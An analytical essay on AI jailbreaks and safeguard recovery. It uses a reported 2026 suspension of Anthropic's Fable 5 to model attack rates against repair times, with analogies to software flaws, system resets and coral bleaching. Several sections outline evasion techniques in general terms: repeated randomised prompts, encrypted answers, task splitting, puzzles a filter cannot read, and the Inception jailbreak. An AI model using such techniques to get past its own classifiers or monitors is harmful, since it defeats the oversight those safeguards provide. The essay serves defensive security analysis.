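Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable's safeguards were meant to keep those abilities from the general public, and Anthropic doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch.

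According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic had warned at launch that somebody would probably find one eventually.

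At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

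| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the directive |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models | −3 |
| 12 June | The directive arrives and Anthropic cuts off all users | 0 |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations | 14 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models | 18 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a broader classifier | 19 |

The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners. Other people had reported possible jailbreaks to Anthropic by 12 June, but the company considered them harmless or minor and hasn't published their dates.

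### Repair and clearance

Customers waited 19 days, but the repair may have taken much less time. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it hasn't said when the classifier was ready or when the Amazon researchers found the technique. If they found it after the launch, the repair took at most three weeks. At Anthropic's usual pace of one to ten days, the fix may have been ready a week or more before the government lifted the controls.

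The exposure window was much shorter. Attackers had little more than three days to use the jailbreak on Fable before Anthropic cut off every user, including anyone who knew it. A shutdown prevents attackers from using any vulnerability, even one nobody has found yet, but only while the model stays off.

Anthropic had to do more than repair the classifier to get the controls lifted. In *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the company promised to watch for and address security risks, help write standards for later models, and tell officials about malicious use. These promises don't themselves fix the vulnerability that Amazon's researchers found. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic made them.

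Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the new classifier alone hardly explains why the department changed its mind.

The 99 per cent figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report. Modified versions may get through more often, as they did in the benchmark by Peng and colleagues. An attacker could also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63 per cent. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need.

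### A threat or routine security work?

The government has given little public explanation of its concern. Its letter cited national security without details, and Anthropic said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak by the evening of 12 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

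There was a reasonable case for acting quickly, because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model and a jailbreak might have given the public the abilities that Anthropic called unmatched. Three days after launch, it was hard to be sure how much the technique could unlock. But a ban on foreigners is a strange remedy, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and wrote that AI companies now need to consider whether to check their users' nationality.

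Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In its later post, the company said Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, a fact the 12 June statement had left out. It tested eight other models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

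Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. The company rated every jailbreak of Fable reported by 30 June as minor. It suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argues that if a narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling a model, companies would essentially have to stop releasing new models.

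Both sides can be right, because they apply different standards. Somebody did get past a safeguard, and Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop it happening again. But the tests on other models suggest that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anyone with access to those models and the report could repeat the tests. However, Anthropic had a commercial interest in a reassuring answer, and its tests covered only the flaws in one report, not everything the technique might have found in other software.

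Some outside experts thought the government had misunderstood what it saw. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and said Anthropic was not paying her. She told The Atlantic that the report showed "the model working as intended" for defence (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison, a software developer, complained that non-technical officials had heard for months how dangerous such models were and now seemed ready to ban any model that helps people secure their code.

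But Moussouris herself says Fable refused to help at first, so the safeguard did initially block something. If she is right that the work was purely defensive, the new classifier has made Fable less useful to defenders without making anyone safer.

### The cost to legitimate users

Many users found Fable's safeguards too broad even before the suspension. The day after launch, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had retreated from hidden limits on the model after AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage".

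The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When Fable blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so the user usually gets a weaker answer rather than none. Anthropic says it will keep refining the classifier to reduce these errors, but it hasn't published how common they are.

If the new classifier wrongly blocks one more request in every 200, a programmer who sends 100 requests a day would run into an extra block every other day. At that rate, the extra blocks would take more than ten years to affect as many requests as 19 days without the model. The classifier therefore seems much less disruptive than losing the model for most customers, though people who work in security probably get far more than their share of the blocks.

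Customers also lose some privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and respond to jailbreaks, and it admits that this policy has hurt its relations with customers.

### Jailbreaks marked as resolved

More reports of jailbreaks followed Fable's return. On 14 July, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026) described several methods that had drawn dangerous instructions from nearly all the major language models. Kuszmar called for slower deployment, more openness and large-scale safety research. A week later, *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that a hacker had built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. In October, journalists got past the safeguards of Opus 4.6, an older Claude model (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election*).

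These reports came 32, 7 and 92 days apart, counting from the June directive. These are intervals between news stories, and the attacks themselves may have started much earlier. The attacks also involved different models, so the intervals are of little use for estimating how often any one safeguard failed.

A complaint in December raised doubts about whether some repairs had worked. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that a researcher and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had described seven jailbreak methods in July. He reported the two that worked on Claude to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's initial public offering, he tried one again, and the same prompts still worked. By his account, even the most basic blocklist would have stopped them, and Anthropic had not answered his messages.

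The July publication was probably Kuszmar's article, since the subject and month match. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dates the share sale to 19 November, so the method still worked about four months after the article came out.

The method may have been public for much longer. The researcher calls it Inception, and CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a warning issued on 25 April 2025, describes a jailbreak with the same name. The Hacker News (2025) listed Claude among the affected services. If the two jailbreaks are the same, the method still worked almost 19 months after the first public warning, whereas Anthropic repaired the Fable jailbreak within about three weeks. The US government backed the Fable report, which kept a flagship product offline, so that repair time may be a poor guide to how quickly Anthropic handles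 other reports.

The retest is one researcher's claim, but Anthropic could easily check it because he says he used the same prompts. Even if he is right, the weakness may not have been there the whole time. Anthropic may have closed the report without fixing anything, in which case the recovery period has not ended. It may also have fixed the weakness and later reintroduced it with a new model, or fixed it in one Claude model but not another.

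A successful retest also would not mean that every safeguard had failed. Kuszmar's methods produced dangerous information about weapons and drugs, but Claude's classifiers cover only certain subjects. A method can get past the model's training on one subject and still be blocked by the classifiers on another.

### How long jailbreaks lasted before 2026

Older research also found that jailbreaks could remain usable for months. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. The five most effective got answers to about 95 per cent of forbidden questions from the two OpenAI models that ran ChatGPT at the time. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. They also found 28 accounts whose users had kept improving their prompts for over 100 days.

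The 240-day figure comes from the oldest of five prompts that the researchers singled out for working so well, so it isn't a typical lifetime. It also doesn't measure recovery time exactly, because a prompt can stay on a website long after a developer has blocked it, or keep working in private use after its author has deleted it. But this prompt still worked when the researchers tested it, so OpenAI had evidently not fixed the vulnerability permanently by then.

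Later research had a similar result. Futurism reports that computer scientists at Ben-Gurion University found a technique that still worked on many leading models more than seven months after its discovery.

If jailbreaks really stayed usable for 240 days on average, the open-hole formula implies that a new one could appear only about once every six years for a safeguard to have no open hole 90 per cent of the time. With five-day repairs, one could appear about every seven weeks. Developers can now update separate classifiers quickly, so the figures from 2023 are a poor estimate of how fast they can respond today. However, the December complaint suggests that some jailbreaks may still last as long as they did then.

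### Dates laboratories would have to publish

The Fable case doesn't show whether attacks outpace repairs. Anthropic switched the model off, so nobody could attack it between 12 June and 1 July, and we can't know whether another jailbreak would have succeeded before the new classifier was ready.

The case also provides very little information about the attack rate. Suppose the technique in Amazon's report was the first successful jailbreak, that it came three days after launch, and that jailbreaks arrive at random. With only that one wait as data, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average time between jailbreaks runs from less than a day to about four months. The case is also unlikely to be typical, because it became famous for how quickly the government reacted.

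Repair times matter just as much. With a new jailbreak appearing every three days on average, a company would have no unfixed jailbreak 72 per cent of the time if it took one day to fix each, but only 4 per cent of the time if it took ten. Anthropic usually takes one to ten days, a range that includes both cases.

To settle the question, laboratories would have to publish several dates for each jailbreak, including the minor ones.

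| Date | What outsiders could work out from it |
|---|---|
| First successful use | The attack interval, by comparing one jailbreak with the next |
| First report or alert | How long the jailbreak went unnoticed |
| Release of the fix on each model | Recovery time, and which models stayed exposed |
| Successful retest by someone outside the company | Whether the fix worked |
| Any later success with the same method | Whether the hole reopened |

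Companies could publish these dates without revealing how a jailbreak works. They would also need to say how serious each jailbreak was, because quick fixes for many minor jailbreaks could make the average repair time short even if a dangerous one kept working for months.

Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing, so officials may soon know some of these dates even if the public doesn't. The date of first use will be the hardest to establish, because if someone uses a jailbreak for several months before anyone notices, Anthropic may already have deleted the earliest conversations under its 30-day rule.

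## Does each repair leave the defence stronger than before?

Most of the models so far assume that a repair only restores the old level of protection. But defenders also learn how a jailbreak worked when they fix it, and attackers can't use a fixed weakness again. If each attack makes the next one harder, frequent attacks might strengthen a safeguard, and comparing the attack interval with the recovery time would exaggerate the danger. Whether that happens depends largely on whether a safeguard can run out of weaknesses.

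### Shrinking and refilling pools

Suppose a program has 100 holes, and each month attackers discover 5 per cent of those that remain. If developers fix each one for good and add no new ones, attackers find five holes in the first month but only about one every four months after five years.

Pools of holes can also refill, because new features bring new holes and a faulty fix can open another. A fix that blocks only the known attack may leave a variant, a closely related flaw that attackers can use instead. The table uses the open-hole formula, with new features adding two holes a month, one fix in four leaving another hole, and each hole taking seven days to close once attackers have found it.

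| Time | Shrinking pool: holes found per month | Shrinking pool: time with no open hole | Refilling pool: holes found per month | Refilling pool: time with no open hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0 | 32% | 5.0 | 32% |
| After 1 year | 2.7 | 54% | 4.1 | 39% |
| After 5 years | 0.2 | 95% | 2.9 | 51% |
| Long run | 0 | 100% | 2.7 | 54% |

A refilling pool eventually settles at a size where as many holes enter as leave. Let a be the number that attackers find each month, c the number that new features add, and f the average number that each fix leaves behind. The pool loses a holes a month and gains c + fa, so a = c + fa, which gives

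a = c/(1 − f).

When c is 2 and f is 0.25, attackers find 2.7 holes a month. Perfect fixes would lower that to 2. If each fix left at least one hole behind on average, the pool would grow without limit.

The formula doesn't include how hard attackers search. If they search twice as hard, they find more holes at first, but the pool of holes then shrinks by half and they are back to finding 2.7 a month. Searching by defenders has a lasting effect. If they find half of the holes first, attackers find only 1.3 a month.

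### Do software flaws run out?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla fitted a shrinking-pool model to the flaws reported by May 2003 in versions of Windows, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux. He found no significant overall decline in any of the four. When he grouped flaws from a wider set of programs by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

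Rescorla concluded that looking for flaws might not be worthwhile, because disclosing one tells every attacker about it while many machines are still unpatched. Suppose attacks after disclosure would cost $2 million. If the flaw were kept secret and attackers found it themselves, the total would be $3 million, because they would do another $1 million of damage before anyone noticed. If they never found it, the cost would be zero. Disclosure is therefore cheaper only if the chance of rediscovery is above two-thirds. Rescorla's best fit for Solaris, which was very uncertain, implies a chance of rediscovery of about 8 per cent a year.

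Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), got a different result for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritised security. They traced 140 flaws reported between 1998 and 2005 to the versions that had introduced them. Most were already in the first version they studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. They estimated that about two-thirds of the old flaws had been found by the end of the period. The number still undiscovered fell slowly, since finding half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years.

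These results conflict less than they seem to. The decline in OpenBSD became statistically significant only after six years, and two of Rescorla's four programs had been out for only about three, so he could easily have missed a decline that slow. He also relied on a database that often left out older affected versions, whereas Ozment and Schechter checked the code itself. But they couldn't measure how hard people were searching, and reports also fall when researchers lose interest in old code.

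OpenBSD also gained new flaws over time, as 53 of the 140 arrived with later versions. One of these versions had nearly four times as many reported flaws per line of new or altered code as the original. It introduced OpenSSL, a library for encrypting internet traffic, and another security tool, and both may have attracted more scrutiny than ordinary code.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years and added the Firefox browser. Both programs became more secure, although their developers weren't necessarily writing safer code. However, XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* reports no clear trend across projects, but strong rises or falls in some.

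### Fixes that miss a variant

Zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is available. Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) found that a quarter of that year's zero-days were closely related to previously disclosed flaws. The share was at least nine of 18 in the first half of 2022 (Stone, 2022) and 17 of 41 for the whole year, according to Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023). Follina, the Microsoft flaw that spies and ransomware gangs used in 2022, was a variant of one that attackers had exploited the year before.

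Even a complete fix may not last. Developers of WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, fully fixed one flaw in 2013 and accidentally brought it back in 2016. Attackers were exploiting it in 2022.

Google calls a patch complete if it removes every way of exploiting the flaw and covers every place where the same mistake occurs. Vendors often block only the route used in the sample attack they received.

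In the long run, f is also the share of newly found holes that earlier fixes left behind. If Google's 17 out of 41 were typical, complete fixes would reduce discoveries by about 41 per cent. That share may not be typical, because attackers may prefer variants, which take less work to find. Google adds that investigators may have become better at recognising variants.

Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days in 2025, within the previous four years' range of 60 to 100 a year. A steady count is more consistent with new vulnerabilities replacing patched ones than with a shrinking supply, though improved detection could hide a decline.

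Google acknowledges that it can be hard to make a patch both quick and complete. The formula shows when a quick but less complete patch is better. With a repair time of R, the average number of open holes, aR, is cR/(1 − f). Suppose a careful fix takes six days and leaves 0.1 holes behind on average (f = 0.1), while a quick one takes three days. The quick fix results in fewer open holes on average as long as it leaves fewer than 0.55 behind.

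### Has AI begun to empty the pool?

The refilling pool suggests what to expect when AI makes holes easier to find. If new tools triple the share of holes that people find each month, monthly discoveries jump from 2.7 to eight. They fall to about four after a year and eventually return to 2.7, because people have found much of the old stock and new code keeps adding holes at the same rate as before.

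In November 2026, Linus Torvalds was cautious about whether the flood of AI-prompted Linux patches had peaked. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes him passing on a colleague's claim that fixes were coming in faster than new reports for BPF, a part of the Linux kernel (the core of the system) that runs small programs safely. Torvalds said this "sounds lovely if true". He thought most other areas hadn't reached that point. In August he had called large numbers of fixes the new normal, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026).

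Even if the claim about BPF is right, it shows only that the backlog is shrinking. A team that hires more people can work through its backlog while new reports keep arriving at the same rate. Finding fewer new flaws in equally thorough searches would be evidence that fewer remain undiscovered.

New code is also arriving faster. Developers made a record 19,671 changes for the next version of Linux, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). Some changes fix flaws, but any change can introduce a new one. The kernel developer Lorenzo Stoakes cut back on reviewing other people's code because AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed him. If fewer experts check new code, more flaws will probably get through.

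Better models could also find flaws that today's tools miss, which would start another surge. Hendrix and Faler report that in mid-November, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, predicted a "vulnerability tsunami" within a few months.

AI weakens Rescorla's case against looking for flaws. He assumed that people find flaws in no particular order, so two people rarely find the same one at about the same time. In May 2026, Linux's security team warned that several researchers using AI tend to find the same bugs at once, "often on the same day", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Attackers with the same tools would probably find many of those bugs too, so fixing them removes flaws that attackers could have used. Google saw a similar overlap in 2022 and considered it good for defenders, because one fix can then disable several attackers' tools.

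### Are language models getting harder to jailbreak?

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. For requests about biological weapons, the experts broke the earlier model in ten minutes with a publicly known method, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak to break the later one.

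The institute attributes such progress to better safety training, extra monitoring and quicker repair of jailbreaks. But because it compared two different models, its figures don't show how much the repairs contributed. A more direct test would be to attack the same system after each repair and see whether the next jailbreak takes longer to find.

Progress has also been uneven. Some recent models still fell to simple, widely available jailbreaks, and experts often needed much less time to jailbreak models on subjects other than biology. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the institute, puts the time at about 30 minutes to about five hours, depending on the company.

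In a public competition, more capable models were hardly any safer, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to attack. Releasing a more capable model can even introduce new vulnerabilities after old ones have been repaired, for example if the model understands a code or language that the classifier screening it can't read.

In 2026 the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This is close to the seven hours for biology, but the subjects differ, so the similar times don't show that progress has stopped.

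Increasing the time it takes to find a jailbreak from ten minutes to seven hours is a big improvement, but it gives little protection against persistent attackers. Even if each repair takes only five days, one new jailbreak every seven weeks leaves a safeguard vulnerable 10 per cent of the time. If attackers worldwide were as skilled as the institute's experts and never found the same jailbreak twice, they could reach that rate with a combined total of about one hour of searching a week.

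Expert time is also becoming a less useful measure, because the UK AI Security Institute has shown that software can generate universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. The research group FAR.AI instead estimates how much an attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol costing less than about $14,000, but broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Attackers can therefore avoid the stronger safeguards if a less protected model is good enough for their purpose.

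A model that survives one set of tests can still be broken. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### Will there always be another jailbreak?

The UK institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. That doesn't prove that every possible system has one, but several theorists have tried to show that no safeguard can be perfect.

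In 2023 Yotam Wolf and colleagues treated a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved source of text and a badly behaved one. Safety training makes the bad source less likely without removing it. Each sentence in a prompt that is more likely to come from the bad source than the good one shifts the odds towards the bad source. Suppose the odds start at a million to one against the bad source, and each sentence is ten times as likely to come from it as from the good one. After six sentences the odds are even, and after eight they are 100 to one in favour of the bad source. If more safety training made the bad source a thousand times less likely, an attacker would need only three more sentences to reach the same odds.

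This argument assumes that training never reduces the chance of bad behaviour to exactly zero, that the model behaves like such a mixture when prompted, and that attackers can make their prompts long enough. It applies to the model alone, so a separate classifier might still catch the prompt or the answer.

Classifiers also have limits. David Glukhov and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a user could get past them by asking a model to encrypt its answer, or by splitting a dangerous task into harmless questions. In 2025 Sarah Ball and colleagues proved that, for some models, no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. An attacker can hide a request in a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve but the filter doesn't. The proof depends on unproved assumptions in cryptography about how hard such puzzles are. A developer could block everything the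 filter can't read, but that would also block some harmless requests.

All these arguments are about whether a jailbreak exists, not how much effort it would take to find. A safeguard might have an unlimited number of jailbreaks and still be useful if each took a year to discover. Attackers tend to find the easiest ones first, so repairs can make the next one harder to find even if there are always more. The trend in search effort therefore tells the defender more than a proof that another jailbreak always exists.

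### Hardening, or the loss of the weakest?

A single serious shock can lead to lasting improvement. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that could expose passwords and encryption keys. By the end of 2016, people had found and fixed 91 flaws in the library, its developers were making three times as many changes a month, and the code had become much simpler, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020). Someone who only counted known flaws might have thought OpenSSL was getting worse. The code improved because of the work people did after Heartbleed, so a project that gets less attention after an attack may not improve at all.

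A system can seem to harden when it has only lost its weakest parts. The Great Barrier Reef, for example, suffered severe heatwaves in 2016 and 2017. Terry Hughes and colleagues reported in 2019 that its northern reefs bleached less in 2017 than their response in 2016 would have predicted. The surviving corals may have become more tolerant of heat, but the first heatwave had also killed many of the most sensitive ones.

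Deaths alone could greatly reduce the share of a reef's corals that bleach in a second heatwave. Suppose a reef has 50 sensitive corals, of which 80 per cent bleach in a heatwave, and 50 hardy ones, of which 20 per cent do. The first heatwave bleaches half of all the corals. If 40 of the sensitive corals then die, the reef has lost 40 per cent of its corals, and an identical heatwave bleaches only 30 per cent of the rest, even though none of them has become hardier.

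Researchers can separate the two explanations by comparing corals of the same kind. In 2012 James Guest and colleagues reported that some normally sensitive types had bleached unusually little in Singapore and Malaysia during a 2010 heatwave. Those reefs had also bleached in 1998, while a reef in Indonesia that had escaped in 1998 bleached in the usual pattern. This suggests that some corals had adapted, though the less affected reefs had also experienced more variable temperatures. Adaptation has limits, and the Great Barrier Reef bleached widely again in 2020, 2022 and 2024.

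AI developers can also reduce jailbreaks by making their models less useful. If a company blocks every question about viruses, fewer jailbreaks on that subject will succeed, but medical students will lose a source of help. To find out whether a repair made the safeguard better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, the company would have to compare the success rates of attacks on the same subjects before and after the repair, at the same rate of wrongful refusals.

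## How can recovery be kept ahead of attack?

A safeguard that always has more weaknesses has to recover faster than attackers can break it. Defenders can repair holes sooner, reset systems before detecting an attack, make attacks less frequent, or limit what attackers gain while a hole is open.

### Why faster releases stop helping

Many developers hold finished fixes until the next scheduled release. Suppose attackers find jailbreaks at random at an average rate of a per day, the developer takes L days to build each fix, and releases come every C days. At a moment u days after the latest release, the open jailbreaks are those that attackers found in the last L + u days, because fixes for older ones were ready in time. The chance that there are none is e^(−a(L + u)). Averaging this over u from 0 to C gives the share of time with no open jailbreak:

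e^(−aL)(1 − e^(−aC))/(aC).

The table assumes two finds a month.

| Time to build a fix | Monthly releases | Weekly | Daily | As soon as the fix is ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 22% | 41% | 50% | 51% |
| 5 days | 31% | 57% | 69% | 72% |
| 2 days | 38% | 70% | 85% | 88% |

No release schedule can raise the share above e^(−aL), the figure in the last column. A developer who needs five days to build a fix gains a lot by moving from monthly to daily releases, but very little by releasing more often than that. Keeping daily releases but building each fix in four days would help slightly more, raising the share to 74 per cent.

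Short cycles also make it harder for attackers to exploit the schedule. With monthly releases and five days to build a fix, a jailbreak stays open for 20 days on average. An attacker who times the first use so that the fix narrowly misses a release gets 35 days. With daily releases, the same timing adds only half a day to the average.

L also has to include the time before anyone notices the jailbreak. If noticing it takes 30 days and building the fix takes five, the safeguard is free of open jailbreaks only 9 per cent of the time, even with daily releases. In that case, better monitoring or a larger bounty would help more than faster releases.

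Fast repair has worked in tests on language models. Weekly retraining kept the jailbreak detector built by Piet and colleagues accurate, though their attackers weren't trying to evade it. More frequent releases require more testing. If every release needs four hours of checks, moving from monthly to daily releases raises the total from four hours a month to 120. Skimping on those checks is risky, and Hendrix and Faler cite recent outages as a sign that rushed patches are already breaking things.

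Software customers also have to install the updates that vendors release. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to expect a rush of updates. It advised them to turn on hot-patching, which updates software without interrupting service, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*. On 1 December, after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, the NCSC urged organisations to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

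Even a response within hours can be too slow. Coker (2026) reports in *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* that attackers tried to exploit PHP2Shell, a flaw disclosed in October, within 19 minutes of its publication. Amazon had detected an attempt to exploit it four days before publication.

### Resetting systems before anyone sees an attack

Repair normally starts when someone notices an attack, so it does nothing about intruders who stay hidden. In 1991 the cryptographers Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung described a "mobile adversary", an attacker who can control only a few of a network's computers at once but keeps moving between them. Over a year, such an attacker might control every computer at some point and collect all the network's secrets. The defence is to clean every computer regularly, whether or not it seems infected, and replace its secrets.

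Defenders can keep recovery ahead of attack even when a secret has to stay the same. Suppose the secret is the number 42, and two computers store 30 and 12, which add up to 42. Every week the computers agree on a random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. If that number is 7, they now store 37 and 5, which still add up to 42. An attacker who stole the 30 last week and the 5 this week has two numbers that add up to 35, which doesn't reveal the secret. To learn it, the attacker has to break into both computers in the same week. In 1995 Amir Herzberg and colleagues published a method of this kind that works with many computers.

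In 2000 Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov applied regular cleaning to a file service. It runs on several computers, called replicas, which each hold a copy of the files and vote on every answer. With four replicas, the service still works correctly if an attacker controls one of them. The replicas take turns restarting from a clean copy of the program, replacing their keys and checking their files against the others. A hardware timer triggers each restart, so an intruder can't postpone it. The service can survive any number of break-ins over its lifetime, provided attackers compromise fewer than a third of the replicas within any one cycle of restarts. In the researchers' experiments, even short cycles barely slowed the service.

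However, a restart removes the intruder without fixing the vulnerability that let them in. Hourly restarts leave an intruder very little time if breaking in takes a week of skilled work, but an intruder whose automated script can do it in a minute will have access for most of every hour. Replicas that run identical software also share its flaws, so the same script could take over all four at once.

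### Timing resets against an opponent

van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, used a game to study how often defenders should reset a system. An attacker and a defender compete for a resource, such as a password or a server. Either can take control at any moment by paying a fixed cost, but neither sees the other's moves. A player finds out who was in control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time it controls the resource, minus the cost of its moves.

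Suppose the defender resets a server every ten days, the attacker breaks in every 30, and neither knows the other's timing. On average, a break-in comes halfway between resets, so the attacker controls the server for five days out of every 30, or a sixth of the time. If the defender resets it every five days, that falls to a twelfth.

Frequent resets can also make attacking unprofitable. Suppose a break-in costs the attacker as much as five days of control are worth. If the defender resets more often than every ten days, each break-in yields less than five days of control on average, so attacking loses money. But resets also cost the defender. If each one costs as much as one day of control is worth, resetting every ten days uses up a tenth of the server's value. When a break-in and a reset cost the same, each side controls the server half the time and spends everything it gains on break-ins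 or resets. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend making resets cheap, for example by running services on virtual machines that staff can quickly replace with clean copies.

Regular resets fail against an attacker who learns the schedule. The table shows the share of time the attacker controls the server if the attacker and defender each move every ten days on average.

| Defender's resets | Attacker doesn't know when the last reset was | Attacker knows |
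|---|---|---|
| Exactly every ten days | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| At random, every ten days on average | 63% | 63% |

An attacker who knows the schedule breaks in just after each reset and keeps control until the next one. If resets are random, the attacker can't use the time of the last one to predict the next, and so can do no better than break in at regular intervals. But random timing wastes some resets by putting them close together. In numerical tests, van Dijk and colleagues found that the defender did better by waiting a fixed time plus a random time after each reset.

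Resets could be useful for AI agents, because a developer can run each task on a fresh virtual machine and delete whatever the agent left behind. They don't help much against jailbreaks, because a restarted classifier has the same blind spots as before. The developer would have to replace it with one trained differently.

### Making attacks rarer

When a fixed team repairs holes one at a time, a small drop in the attack rate can greatly shorten repair times. In the earlier queue example, reducing new holes from nine a month to eight cuts the mean time to repair from 30 days to 15. A developer can slow attackers down by limiting how many requests each account can send and by banning accounts that keep triggering the safeguards.

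The number of attempts affects how often attacks succeed. In 2024 John Hughes, Sara Price and colleagues repeatedly submitted harmful requests with random changes to their letters and capitals. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, they got OpenAI's GPT-4o to give harmful answers to 89 per cent of the requests and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78 per cent. The success rate rose steadily with the number of attempts, which suggests that limiting attempts would have reduced it, although they didn't test this.

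A limit of 500 requests a day per account would spread 10,000 attempts over 20 days, but an attacker with 20 accounts could make them all in one day. If the company also banned any account after 50 blocked requests, the attacker might need 200 accounts. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. Identity checks make this harder, but they also make the service less private and harder to use. Bans can also hit innocent people, such as researchers testing the safeguards, whose requests can look exactly like an attacker's.

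Researchers can also delay attacks by temporarily keeping new flaws secret. Google Project Zero, for example, normally gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. This keeps most attackers from learning about the flaw before a patch exists, but customers don't know they need other protection in the meantime. Secrecy is becoming less reliable because several people using AI now often find the same flaw at about the same time. The early attempt to exploit PHP2Shell shows that someone else may already know about a flaw its discoverers are keeping secret.

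### Taking down attack services

Police sometimes try to make attacks rarer by closing the services that sell them. Booters are websites that charge as little as a few dollars a month to flood a victim's internet connection with traffic. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) followed what happened after police in several countries seized many booters' web addresses.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
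|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40%, for at most about six weeks | No clear effect |

The December seizures took half of working booters offline. Those that came back had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than before, so the seizures did lasting damage to individual businesses. But two of the largest booters survived both operations, and new ones opened. Attacks also often decline around Christmas, so the seizures may have caused only part of the drop in attacks.

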